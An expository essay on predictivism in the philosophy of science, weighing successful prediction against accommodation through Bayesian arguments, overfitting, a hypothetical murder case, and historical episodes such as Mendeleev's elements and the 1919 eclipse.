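Maher's own explanation starts with an example in which two people predict the 100th toss of a coin. The first watches 99 tosses, which look random, then lists the results and predicts that the next will be heads. The second predicts all 100 results before the first toss, including heads on the 100th, and is right about the first 99. Most people Maher asked gave heads on the 100th toss a probability of about one half in the first case and close to 1 in the second.

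The two people made the same claim, and the same 99 results agree with it. But the second person's success suggests that they have some way of foreseeing the tosses. Suppose we initially give this a one-in-a-billion chance and assume that anyone without such a method is guessing. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability 1 in 2⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the correct predictions raise the odds in favor of a reliable method to roughly 6 × 10²⁰ to 1. The person who reads back the results would get them right with or without such a method, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at one in a billion.

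If *r* is our credence that a person's method is reliable, and a guesser has an even chance on the next toss, then

$$P(\text{100th toss as stated}) = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r)$$

which is nearly 1 for the predictor and barely above one half for the other person. Maher thought scientific theories gain from prediction in the same way, through what it reveals about the method that produced them. He cited the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev's forecasts of undiscovered elements.

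The proof needs many assumptions, and Maher acknowledged that the conclusion can fail without them. If we are already certain that the method is reliable, or that it is guesswork, learning that the person predicted the results changes nothing. Learning this can even count against the claim. Suppose the experimenter tossed the coin in advance and asks for a prediction of all 100 tosses only if the last one was tails. Then the fact that somebody was asked to predict is evidence against heads on that toss.

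Eric Barnes objected that a correct prediction in Maher's coin example is less impressive if many people are guessing. If 1,000 people each guess ten tosses, about one of them should get all ten right by luck, which is no reason to trust that person's next guess. For 99 tosses, around 6 × 10²⁹ people would have to guess before we should expect one to get them all right by luck, so the objection doesn't defeat Maher's example. But real scientific predictions are seldom that improbable, and many scientists make them.

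Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate, starting and ending with tails. One person predicts the sequence and another watches it, and both say that the 100th toss will be heads. In this version we trust them about equally, even though one predicted the tosses and the other accommodated them. Lange concluded that this difference can't have caused our reaction to the original case.

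He argued that it depends on whether confirming one part of a claim gives us reason to believe the rest. In an *arbitrary conjunction*, such as "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number", it doesn't. A list of 99 random-looking tosses, recorded by someone who watched them and then added a guess about the next, seems to be an arbitrary conjunction too. When somebody predicts the same list correctly, we start to suspect that something we haven't noticed connects the tosses. If the tosses alternate between heads and tails, we can see a pattern without the predictor's help.

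Lange's example limits Maher's account more than it refutes it. In the alternating case, the predictor's record is still evidence of a good method, but it adds little because anyone who has seen the tosses already has a good method.

### Fudging and overfitting

Peter Lipton argued that a theorist who has to accommodate a known result may be tempted to add an assumption that fits poorly with the rest of the theory, as the defenders of phlogiston did when they gave it negative weight. He called this *fudging*, and a theorist who doesn't know the result can't do it. In principle, other scientists could check the theory for fudges without considering its history. But people judge the coherence of their own work badly, so a theorist may see more support for a theory than it has. Knowing that the theorist accommodated the result is therefore a useful warning.

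Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, takes a similar view of why scientists insist on advance predictions. He argues that probability theory does not distinguish between predicting a fact and explaining it afterward, because a hypothesis gives the fact the same probability in both cases. He sees the insistence on prediction as a custom that protects people from their own mistakes, especially from changing their account of what a theory implied once they know what happened. His example is natural selection, which in the nineteenth century mostly explained what naturalists had already seen. He says the people it convinced were reasoning correctly, even though they broke the custom.

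Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give the worry about accommodation a precise form. Measurements contain random error, so a curve that passes through every data point is following the errors as well as the real pattern. This is *overfitting*, and it makes for bad forecasts. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how accurately a family of curves will predict new data:

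$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

Here M is the family, such as all straight lines, L(M) is the member of the family that fits the data best, and *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in M. A straight line has two, its slope and its height. Extra parameters always allow a closer fit, which raises the logarithm, but each one also lowers the score by one point.

Suppose we measure *y* at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 and get 2, 5, 5, 9, 9 and 12. The true relation is *y* = 2*x*, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A fifth-degree polynomial has six parameters, enough to pass through all six points. Apart from a constant that is the same for the line and the polynomial, the logarithm of each one's likelihood is minus half the sum of its squared differences from the measurements.

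| Curve | *k* | Sum of squared misses | Score | Forecast at *x* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best straight line | 2 | 3.77 | −3.89 | 13.6 |
| Fifth-degree polynomial | 6 | 0 | −6.00 | 70 |

The polynomial fits all six points perfectly but gives an absurd forecast at *x* = 7, where the true value is 14. The line forecasts that value well, even though it noticeably misses four of the six points.

Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two invented scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Say Penny sees only the first four measurements. If she draws the best straight line through them, she will forecast 10.5 and 12.6 for the other two, which are actually 9 and 12. If she had overfitted with a cubic curve through all four points, she would have forecast 24 and 57. Her success is therefore evidence that she didn't overfit. Annie's close fit isn't evidence that she avoided overfitting, because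 she saw all six measurements before choosing a curve.

But if Annie publishes her curve and the family it came from, anyone can calculate the score, and it no longer matters what she had seen. Prediction has an advantage only for people who lack that information, and Hitchcock and Sober take no position on how often real scientists lack it.

Douglas and Magnus think they are in it most of the time. Akaike's result rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the formula, and somebody has to decide what counts as a family. If someone writes in five of the coefficients of the fifth-degree polynomial above as if they were fixed in advance, and leaves one adjustable, *k* is 1 and the score is −1. That beats the straight line, but the forecast is still 70. This is obviously cheating, but no formal rule separates it from cases where a scientist has good reasons for fixing a coefficient. Nobody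 knows how to count the adjustable parameters of something as broad as Newtonian mechanics, either. A successful forecast is useful partly because it requires none of these decisions. Machine-learning engineers test their models on held-back data for much the same reason, although Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that success on data resembling the training data is still largely accommodation.

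### Results that set a free parameter

John Worrall looks at what scientists use a result for. The core claim of many theories leaves some quantity open, called a free parameter, which scientists set from data. For example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of a sodium lamp's yellow light. A physicist can find it by shining the light through two narrow slits and measuring the spacing of the bright bands on a screen. If the slits are 0.5 millimeters apart, the screen is a meter away and the bands are 1.18 millimeters apart, the wavelength is 1.18 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000 millimeters, or 590 nanometers.

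Worrall says the measurement gives only *conditional* support. If we already have reason to think that light is a wave, it strongly supports the more specific claim that light is a wave and sodium light has a wavelength of 590 nanometers. It typically doesn't support the wave theory itself, because a different spacing would have led the physicist to infer a different wavelength, not to doubt that light is a wave. Once the wavelength is fixed, the theory predicts the pattern from a single slit. If the slit is 0.1 millimeters wide, the first dark bands should lie 5.9 millimeters from the center. The theory has nothing left to adjust, so this success supports both the specific version and the core claim that light is a wave. Worrall also counts results that follow naturally from a theory's core as support for it. For example, if the earth is a moving planet that sometimes overtakes others, those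 planets should sometimes appear to move backward, whereas an astronomer who assumes a stationary earth has to add circles to get the same effect.

For Worrall, how much a result supports a theory depends on whether anyone needed that result to arrive at the theory. It doesn't matter what the physicist had in mind or which measurement came first. This avoids the common complaint that predictivism makes a theory's standing depend on its creator's private thoughts.

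It also brings him close to the opponents of predictivism. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that this reason and the data together make a stronger case than the data alone. If the hypothesis was just a lucky guess, proposing it before seeing the data adds nothing to the case.

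Howson worked this out for free parameters. Suppose theory A implies the result E, while theory B has a free parameter with ten equally likely settings, only one of which gives E. To use invented numbers, A and B each start with a credence of 0.20, and the other 0.60 belongs to theories that together give E a probability of 0.1. The version of B with the right setting starts at 0.02, a tenth of B's credence. The overall probability of E is 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.28.

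| | Before E | After E |
|---|---|---|
| A, which predicts E | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| B with the setting that fits E | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| B with any setting | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| All other theories | 0.60 | 0.21 |

A ends up ten times as credible as the fitted version of B, but it was already ten times as credible before E was taken into account. Both imply E, so E multiplied the credence of each by the same factor, about 3.6. On this view, predictivists are right that the two theories differ in credibility, but they wrongly attribute the difference to successful prediction when it comes from the priors. The core of B loses credence in this example, because it made E less likely than the alternatives did on average.

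Howson's argument works against strong predictivism, but less clearly against weak predictivism, which philosophers had not yet distinguished from the strong kind when he and Keynes wrote. Someone who knows the prior probabilities doesn't need to know whether the theory came before the evidence, but an outsider often can't judge those probabilities and may reasonably treat a prediction as a sign that the theorist had good independent reasons for the theory.

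Barnes built a theory of predictivism on this. When a respected scientist backs a theory without relying on a certain result, her colleagues learn that she has other reasons, which they may not share or even know about. If the result then turns out as the theory implies, it supports those reasons as well as the theory. Barnes's account depends on why the scientist endorses the theory, not on how she came up with it. The more strongly she endorses it, the more her success should impress people. A scientist who endorses a theory only because it fits the result gives her colleagues no sign of further reasons.

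### How can a known fact raise any credence?

A Bayesian who wants to say that known facts support a theory runs into a problem that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once scientists are certain of a fact E, its probability is 1, and so is its probability given the theory. Bayes' rule then reduces to

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{1 \times P(T)}{1} = P(T)$$

and E can't change the credence in T at all. Yet in 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it explained the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Few people think he was wrong to do so.

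This *problem of old evidence* arises whether or not Einstein used Mercury's orbit to build his theory. Historians differ on whether he did. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) notes that he was interested in the orbit from early in his search. If he didn't use it, the orbit was a prediction in the sense used here, but it still had a probability of 1.

*The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) replies that Glymour confuses the probability E has now with the probability it had before anyone accepted it. A fact raises our credence in a theory when we learn it, and shouldn't do so again each time we remember it. That seems right for theories that people already had in mind when they learned the fact. But this reply doesn't work for Mercury's orbit, because nobody in the 1850s had a credence in general relativity.

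Howson proposed that we use the credences we *would* have if we didn't know E. Those credences are hard to determine. If physicists had never noticed anything odd about Mercury's orbit, some of their other beliefs would have been different too, and a theory designed to explain the oddity might never have occurred to anyone.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) tries to remove the guesswork by giving every hypothesis a prior in advance, including those nobody has thought of yet. The prior is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis. When someone proposes a new theory, we start from its prior and update on all the old evidence as if the theory had been there from the beginning. A theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out about 1,000 times less credible, which also penalizes theories with clauses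 added to fit the data. But no general procedure can calculate K, so scientists can only approximate these priors.

Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that Einstein learned something new in 1915. Einstein had known about Mercury's orbit for years, but he hadn't known that his equations implied it. Standard Bayesian models can't represent this discovery because they assume that people already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, so Garber relaxed that assumption. His proposal explains why Einstein's own confidence jumped, but not why the orbit should still support the theory for a student who learns the derivation and the theory on the same day.

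Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, deny that there was ever a problem. A likelihood, they say, is how probable E would be if T were true, and we can judge that while knowing that E happened. We can be sure that John won a lottery and still say that his win was very unlikely if the lottery was fair. In the same way, Mercury's drift would be very probable under general relativity and improbable under Newton's theory. They cite a calculation by the astronomer William Jefferys and the statistician James Berger that puts the likelihood ratio at about 30 to 1 in Einstein's favor. Statisticians work this way in practice, and comparing two theories makes it easier, since P(E) cancels. But this is a version of Howson's proposal, because the probabilities it uses are not anybody's current credences.

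### Can accommodation be safer than prediction?

The objections to accommodation so far concern theorists who shape a theory to fit the data. Prediction has its own danger, because researchers who already have a theory can shape the data to fit it. Syrjänen argues that once we count the dangers of prediction too, the dangers of accommodation give no general reason to prefer prediction. He grants that prediction has an advantage in some settings, but thinks it is small enough that a theory can often make up for it by accommodating more evidence. In his view, scientists should judge a theory by how well it performs, including how specific its consequences are and how much they cover, and not by facts about the theorist.

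Dellsén goes further and argues that accommodation has its own advantage. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to get it. She might invent data, drop awkward measurements, or sincerely see what she expects to see, like the French physicists who reported observing the nonexistent "N-rays". A scientist who has no hypothesis yet has no predicted result to favor, and if she wants a theory that fits the data, she can change the theory. Fraud is too common to ignore. In a pooled analysis of surveys that Dellsén cites, about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

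To turn this into a claim about credence, he uses a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for uncertain evidence. If D is the claim that the reported data are accurate, the new credence in a hypothesis H is a weighted average:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P(H \mid D)\,P_{\text{new}}(D) + P(H \mid \text{not-}D)\,P_{\text{new}}(\text{not-}D)$$

Suppose a hypothesis H deserves a credence of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. If we are 98% sure of accommodated data, our credence in H should be 0.79. If we are only 90% sure of predicted data, it should be 0.75.

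The effect disappears for people who collected the data themselves, and nearly disappears where others can easily check the result. Dellsén accepts that prediction may have advantages too, of the kind Maher and Lange describe. He thinks that in most cases predicting facts and explaining known ones each have some advantage, and that it is hard to tell which is larger. In his view, this may be why working scientists often don't seem to care much about the difference.

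Dellsén's argument fits the older, stricter sense of "prediction" better than the one he adopts. The motive to cheat comes from having the hypothesis *before collecting the data*. Dellsén counts Mercury's orbit as a prediction of general relativity because, on his reading of the history, Einstein didn't use it to build the theory. But the astronomers who measured the orbit could not have been trying to support Einstein's theory, since their data are older than it. Neither danger therefore arises when a theory implies an old result that nobody used in building it, because the data weren't collected to suit the theory and the theory wasn't fitted to the data.

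### A murder case

Mortera and Thompson use a criminal case to show how much the order of events can matter. The case is hypothetical but closely follows a real one in Long Beach, California, in which Thompson advised the defense. Someone stabbed a drug dealer to death in a park at night. A police officer saw the defendant running away, and the defendant had the victim's blood on his clothes. The defendant says he came to buy drugs and saw another man stab the dealer.

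Mortera and Thompson start with even odds between guilt and innocence and give each piece of evidence a probability under both stories. For example, a local resident saw nobody but the victim and the defendant near the park. They give this a probability of 0.9 if the defendant is the killer and 0.1 if he was a witness, so it multiplies the odds of guilt by nine. The blood on him barely changes the odds (0.9 against 0.8), because a witness standing close by could easily have got some on him too. This evidence, together with the defendant's running and his silence under questioning, raises the odds of guilt to about 38 to 1, or 97%.

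The defendant then says the killer was "a huge Samoan guy", in a city where about 1% of people are Pacific Islanders. A consultant also reports that one bloodstain at the scene came from neither the victim nor the defendant, and that its DNA profile is about 300 times more probable for a Samoan than for someone from the other groups considered. The probability of guilt falls to 36% if the defendant described the killer without knowing about the DNA report, but is over 90% if he had already seen it.

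The evidence the jury hears is the same either way. What changes is how likely he would be to say "Samoan":

| | He had not seen the report | He had seen the report |
|---|---|---|
| If he is the killer | 0.05 | 1 |
| If a Samoan man is the killer | 1 | 1 |
| If somebody else is the killer | 0 | 0.5 |
| Resulting probability of guilt | 36% | over 90% |

The top row accounts for nearly all of the difference. A guilty man who invents a killer without knowing about the stain has little reason to make him Samoan. Mortera and Thompson put the chance at 0.05, above the 1% Samoan share of the population, because stereotypes about big, tough Samoan men might appeal to a liar. A guilty man who has read the report will certainly say the killer was Samoan.

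A rough hand calculation comes close to their results. Before he speaks, guilt has a weight of 37.6 against 1 for innocence. The 1 divides into 0.01 for a Samoan killer and 0.99 for any other killer. The DNA multiplies the 0.01 by 300, giving 3. The next step is to multiply each weight by the matching number in the table. If he hadn't seen the report, guilt has 37.6 × 0.05 = 1.88, the Samoan killer has 3 and any other killer has 0, so the probability of guilt is 1.88 ÷ 4.88, or about 39%. If he had seen it, the weights are 37.6, 3 and about 0.5, and the probability of guilt is 91%.

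The weight of most evidence doesn't depend on whether it came before or after the theory. For example, blood was no more or less likely to be on a suspect's clothes because of when someone thought of a theory about it. Mortera and Thompson conclude that no general rule favors new evidence over old. The order matters when someone could have used one piece of evidence to shape another, or to shape the theory.

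The same reasoning applies to a scientist who proposes a theory that implies E. If her approach is wrong, she probably won't propose such a theory without having seen E, but she almost certainly will if she has seen it, because she won't publish a theory that doesn't imply it. Her proposing the theory is therefore good evidence that her approach is right if she hadn't seen E, and almost no evidence if she had, even though the theory gives E the same probability in both cases.

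How good the evidence from a successful prediction is depends on how often someone with the wrong idea would have made the same correct prediction, which is hard to estimate. This number corresponds to the 0.05 in the murder case, the chance that a guilty man would have named a Samoan. If that chance were 1%, the hand calculation would give an 11% probability of guilt, and if it were 20%, the probability would be 71%.

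## Have scientists in practice given more weight to successful predictions?

Both sides in the argument over prediction appeal to the history of science. If scientists have trusted theories more for predicting new results than for explaining old ones, they may be responding to something the philosophers' examples leave out. Historians have paid most attention to three cases: a spot of light in the shadow of a disc, the chemical elements that Dmitri Mendeleev said were missing, and the bending of starlight near the sun. In each case, the theory correctly predicted something new and also explained facts scientists had known for years.

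A theory can count as predicting a fact that was already known, so the historical question is whether scientists gave a theory extra credit when the fact was not yet known.

### The spot in the shadow

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin-Jean Fresnel entered a prize competition at the Academy of Sciences in Paris on diffraction, the way light spreads at the edges of objects. Fresnel treated light as waves, while many leading French physicists thought it was a stream of particles. One of the judges, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, worked out that if Fresnel's theory was right, a small round disc lit from a single point should have a bright spot at the center of its shadow. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from that center, so waves passing the edge on all sides arrive in step and reinforce each other. According to Physics World, Poisson was convinced that no such spot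 existed. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found it.

In the usual story, the astonished Academy then accepted the wave theory and gave Fresnel the prize. According to an account from the Académie des sciences, some historians consider this story embellished. Poisson admired Fresnel's mathematics but wasn't really convinced that he should give up Newton's particle theory. Supporters of the particle theory remained active for years, and in 1838 Arago was still proposing an experiment to decide between the two theories.

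The philosopher John Worrall studied the episode in 1989 and concluded that the judges gave the bright spot no special weight. According to Schindler's summary in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, they paid much more attention to Fresnel's explanation of the light and dark bands beside the shadow of a straight edge. Physicists had long known about these bands, but the particle theory had never explained them well.

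The judges may have had a good reason for this. Supporters of the particle theory had tried and failed to explain the bands, which suggested that the bands were unlikely if their theory was true. Nobody had yet tried to explain the bright spot with particles, so it was harder to say how strongly the spot counted against the theory.

Historians and philosophers disagree about the case. Worrall thought the spot and the bands supported the theory equally, but Schindler argues that, even on Worrall's description, the judges gave more weight to the known bands than to the spot. Douglas and Magnus note that Ronald Giere read the episode differently from Worrall. Arago wrote the committee's report, so it is a poor guide to what the more skeptical judges thought. According to Physics World, two scientists had noticed the spot a century earlier without understanding its significance, so it wasn't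 entirely new.

### Mendeleev's missing elements

In 1869 the Russian chemist Mendeleev published a table of the known elements. He arranged them by atomic weight and found that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals, a pattern he called the periodic law. The table had gaps, which he expected undiscovered elements to fill. In 1871 he described three of these elements in detail in *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*. He named them eka-boron, eka-aluminum and eka-silicon after known elements in the same groups.

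Mendeleev estimated an element's properties from those of its neighbors. He illustrated the method with selenium, whose atomic weight chemists already knew. The elements on either side are arsenic (75) and bromine (80), and those above and below are sulfur (32) and tellurium (127.5). Their average atomic weight is 78.6, close to the accepted value of 79 for selenium. But he didn't always follow this method. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, calculate that it gives an atomic weight of 70.9 for eka-aluminum, but Mendeleev published a lower figure and never explained why.

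The French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered eka-aluminum in 1875 and called it gallium.

| Property | Mendeleev's prediction | Gallium |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | about 68 | 69.7 |
| Density (water = 1) | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Atomic volume (weight ÷ density) | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| Melting point | between indium (155°C) and aluminum (660°C) | 30°C |

Three of the four predictions were close, but the melting point was badly wrong. Lecoq de Boisbaudran had identified gallium by its spectrum without knowing about Mendeleev's prediction, so he had no reason to look for a match. At first he insisted that his element differed from Mendeleev's. According to a history of the table from Moscow State University, his first figure for the density disagreed with the prediction, and he later measured it again. He knew what Mendeleev expected by the time he made the second measurement.

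Two more of the predicted elements followed, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882. Patrick Maher, who devised the coin-toss example, saw this as a clear case of scientists rewarding prediction. In his view, chemists doubted Mendeleev when he had only explained the 62 known elements, and became confident once two of the elements he predicted were discovered. Peter Lipton wrote that "sixty accommodations paled next to two predictions".

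Scerri and Worrall found that the medal citation mentions no new elements and praises the "marvellous regularity" among the known ones. The Royal Society also gave the medal jointly to Mendeleev and the German chemist Lothar Meyer, who had produced a very similar table but predicted no new elements.

The historian Stephen Brush had made a more careful case for prediction in 1996. He searched late nineteenth-century journals and textbooks, and concluded that chemists paid little attention to the periodic law until they began to find the missing elements it had predicted. This was the first example he had found of scientists giving substantial weight to a prediction because it came in advance. He thought a new element counted for more than a known one, but "not thirty-one times as much", as would be needed for two new elements to outweigh 62 known ones. Yet when he ranked chemists' reasons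 for accepting the law, he put the pattern among known elements first, Mendeleev's corrections to accepted atomic weights second, and the new elements third.

Scerri and Worrall argued against Brush using his own counts. Of the 197 journal articles from 1871 to 1890 that mentioned the periodic law, 132 didn't mention the successful predictions. Of 244 textbooks, 76 mentioned the law, and 33 of those left out the predictions. They argued that it would be strange for so many texts to omit the predictions if they had been the best evidence for the law.

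But the counts are hard to interpret without a comparison. The other 43 textbooks mentioned the predictions, which is a lot of attention for at most three elements out of more than 60. By 1886–1890, the share mentioning them had risen to 24 of the 32 textbooks that discussed the law. The result may also depend on the country. Kragh (2011), in *The Periodic Table in a National Context*, found that Mendeleev's predictions were the main reason Danish chemists were attracted to his system.

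Both sides agree that the corrected atomic weights impressed chemists. Beryllium, for example, didn't fit the table at its accepted weight, so Mendeleev changed the weight. Chemists later confirmed his value without using the table, by measuring the density of a gaseous beryllium compound. In an 1889 lecture, also titled *The Periodic Law of the Chemical Elements*, Mendeleev said that by requiring such revisions, the law had "exposed itself at once to destruction". The corrections were risky predictions about known elements, and some of them failed. In 1869 he had insisted that tellurium's atomic weight must be between 123 and 126 and could not be 128, but it is 127.6.

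Scerri and Worrall's best example on the other side is argon, which Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay announced in 1895. Nobody had predicted it, and its atomic weight of about 40 matched no gap in the table. Chemists eventually added a new column for argon and similar gases, which Mendeleev called a "glorious confirmation" of his law. Scerri and Worrall argue that this was not just an ad hoc rescue, though it sounds like one, because it could have failed. Each gas had to fit between its neighbors without disturbing the rest of the pattern. The new column also led Ramsay to predict another gas with an atomic weight of 20, and he and a colleague found neon in 1898. They are right about neon, but argon fitted less neatly because it is slightly heavier than potassium, which comes after it. Mendeleev's 1904 table hides this problem by giving argon's weight as 38.

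Mendeleev also predicted elements that don't exist, including one much lighter than hydrogen that he thought made up the ether. Scerri and Worrall suggest that perhaps most of his predictions failed. Stewart counts only three as complete, meaning that Mendeleev forecast a full set of properties as well as an atomic weight, and all three succeeded. Chemists in the 1880s could not have known about most of the failures. They clearly valued the new elements as evidence, but the records don't show that they valued them more than the pattern among the elements already known.

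### Starlight and Mercury's orbit

According to Einstein's general theory of relativity, the sun's gravity bends light that passes near it, so stars close to the sun in the sky should appear slightly out of place. For a star at the sun's edge, the shift should be 1.75 arcseconds. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, about the width of a two-centimeter coin seen from four kilometers away. Newton's theory gives about half as much shift if light falls the way matter does.

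Einstein himself had predicted the smaller shift in 1911. Bad weather and the First World War prevented several early attempts to measure the shift, and Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* calls this perhaps fortunate for him, since he later changed his prediction. If one of those expeditions had succeeded, his later figure of 1.75 arcseconds would have explained a known result that had contradicted his earlier one.

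Astronomers can photograph stars near the sun only during a total eclipse. In May 1919 Arthur Eddington, an English astronomer who already believed the theory, observed one from Príncipe, off West Africa. A second British team went to Sobral in Brazil. Both teams compared their photographs with pictures of the same stars taken when the sun was elsewhere. Seven plates from a small telescope at Sobral gave a shift of 1.98 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.12. Two usable plates from Príncipe gave 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30.

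A larger telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. The star images on its plates were out of focus, and the astronomers suspected that the sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed light into the telescope. They discarded this result and announced that Einstein was right.

The astronomers who measured the eclipse result had a reason for the decision that didn't depend on relativity, but they knew which value each theory predicted when they made it. *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (Mayo, 1996) quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on this weakness of prediction. Einstein couldn't have fitted his theory to the eclipse result, but the people measuring it knew what he had predicted. *Why was Relativity Accepted?* (Brush, 1999) quotes the physicist Francis Everitt, who called the expedition "a model of how not to do an experiment". Bias could also work against Einstein.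 The American astronomer Heber Curtis, who disliked relativity, had one plate from a 1918 eclipse that agreed well with the theory. He averaged it with another that showed no effect and concluded that Einstein was wrong.

The discarded plates had seemed to conflict with Einstein's prediction. In 1979 the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured them with modern equipment and got a shift of about 1.55 arcseconds, which is consistent with the prediction.

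Physicists could compare the eclipse result with an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that they had known about since 1859. Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit nearest the sun, slowly moves around the sun. As Lumen Learning's *Tests of General Relativity* explains, the pull of the other planets causes most of this movement. It accounts for about 531 of the roughly 574 arcseconds that the perihelion advances each century. Astronomers could reliably measure the remaining 43 arcseconds, which Newton's theory could not explain, and general relativity gives the same figure.

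Brush reviewed what physicists and astronomers wrote about the bending of light and Mercury's orbit. In the first two or three years after the eclipse, most physicists who commented treated the two results as equally strong evidence. Over the next couple of decades, experts came to regard Mercury's orbit as stronger evidence, because the measurements were more accurate and the calculation tested a deeper part of the theory. After 1923, Brush found only one physicist, Richard Tolman, who said outright that the bending of light counted for more because Einstein had predicted it in advance. The historian Jeffrey Crelinsten found one astronomer, Donald Menzel, who said something similar.

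Brush thought the eclipse result was at first less secure as evidence because it was new. Theorists had spent decades trying to explain Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory and had found only implausible explanations, such as a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. Hardly anyone had tried to find another explanation for the bending of light, so a good one might still appear. About ten years passed before Einstein's supporters could plausibly say that none had. In terms of Bayes' rule, physicists had a much better idea of how improbable Mercury's orbit was if Einstein was wrong than of how improbable the bending of light was.

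Brush notes that a 1915 letter from Einstein to Arnold Sommerfeld strongly suggests that Einstein used Mercury's orbit in choosing the equations for his theory. Only the two of them knew this at the time, so it can't explain how other physicists weighed the evidence.

The eclipse nevertheless changed more minds than Brush's ranking might suggest. Earman and Glymour (1980) found that British physicists knew about Einstein's success with Mercury before 1919 but were not inclined to accept his theory. Brush agrees that the eclipse forced them to take it seriously. He attributes this to publicity, but the eclipse could also have persuaded them by adding to the evidence from Mercury. Suppose a physicist starts with odds of 1:60 on general relativity. If Mercury's orbit multiplies those odds by 30, they rise to 1:2, and the physicist still thinks the theory is probably false. If the eclipse then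 multiplies them by only 6, they rise to 3:1, and the physicist now thinks the theory is probably true.

| Evidence so far | Odds on general relativity | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 60 | 0.02 |
| Mercury's orbit | 1 : 2 | 0.33 |
| Mercury's orbit and the eclipse | 3 : 1 | 0.75 |

With these invented numbers, the eclipse is five times weaker as evidence than Mercury's orbit, yet it raises the physicist's credence by more, and past one half, because it came second, when the physicist was already close to undecided. Chemists may likewise have taken up the periodic law after the discovery of gallium because earlier evidence had already brought them close to undecided, even if gallium was not the strongest evidence for the law.

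The eclipse didn't convince everyone either. In a talk published by the American Physical Society, Brush says that most astronomers accepted general relativity by 1930. By then they had a second confirmation that gravity bends light, and measurements suggesting that it also reddens light, as Einstein had predicted. Some physicists cared little about any of these tests. When a student asked Einstein what he would have said if the eclipse results had contradicted his theory, he replied that he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct.

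Brush's method probably misses some scientists who gave theories extra credit for successful predictions. He counted scientists only if they said or implied that it mattered whether the prediction came before the fact was known. This was reasonable, because physicists often call any consequence of a theory a "prediction", even one that was already known. But scientists seldom explain in print why they believe a theory. The studies Brush tabulated of how relativity was received in nine countries give reasons for only 26 of the 137 scientists, mathematicians and textbook authors who supported it.

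### What scientists say when asked

Schindler, a philosopher at Aarhus University, surveyed 214 natural scientists, 278 social scientists and 86 philosophers of science, all of whom had a doctorate or were studying for one. He asked them "What do you think is better evidence for a scientific theory?" and had them choose one of three answers.

| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers of science |
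|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena correctly predicted by a theory | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Neither; they count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena explained by a theory | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

Schindler concludes that a small majority of natural scientists favor prediction, contrary to what the historical cases had suggested. Even if his respondents were a random sample, the margin of error for natural scientists would be about seven percentage points, so the true share could be below half. The evidence that more natural scientists favor prediction than explanation is much stronger, because those who had a preference chose prediction nearly five times as often.

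The social scientists' answers are harder to interpret. Schindler suggests that social scientists may undervalue prediction, which might help explain why so many findings in their fields fail to replicate. Or they may have adapted sensibly to a subject in which many causes interact and reliable predictions are rare. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

The respondents were not a random sample. Schindler recruited them through email lists, social media and heads of department, so people interested in such questions were probably more likely to take part. Another 226 people started the survey but didn't finish it. He also acknowledges that scientists may not judge theories the way they say they do.

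The question's wording is also ambiguous. Schindler replaced "accommodation" with "explained" because "accommodation" had confused people in a pilot study. The question therefore doesn't specify whether the scientists used the known phenomena to build the theory, so someone who chose prediction might be a strong predictivist or might only suspect fudging. On a second question, only 26.2% of the natural scientists said that ad hoc hypotheses should never be used, and 54.2% accepted them under certain circumstances.

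### From how scientists judge to how they should

Historical cases show how scientists weighed evidence when a prize or the direction of their own research depended on it. But timing was never the only difference between the results they compared. Astronomers had better data on Mercury's orbit than on the bending of starlight, and Mendeleev's periodic table was supported by dozens of known elements but only three new ones. In a survey, researchers can ask scientists about timing alone, but only for theories in general and with nothing at stake. An experiment could do better by giving scientists the same unfamiliar theory and the same results, and telling only half of them that the theory came first.

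If such an experiment found that nearly all scientists trusted the theory more when it came before the evidence, they might be right to treat prediction as a sign of a good theory, or they might just find predictions exciting. Scerri and Worrall quote the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who helped develop a classification of particles that correctly predicted a new one. He thought the theory would have been just as good if physicists had found the particle first, but that "human nature stands in great awe when a prophecy comes true".

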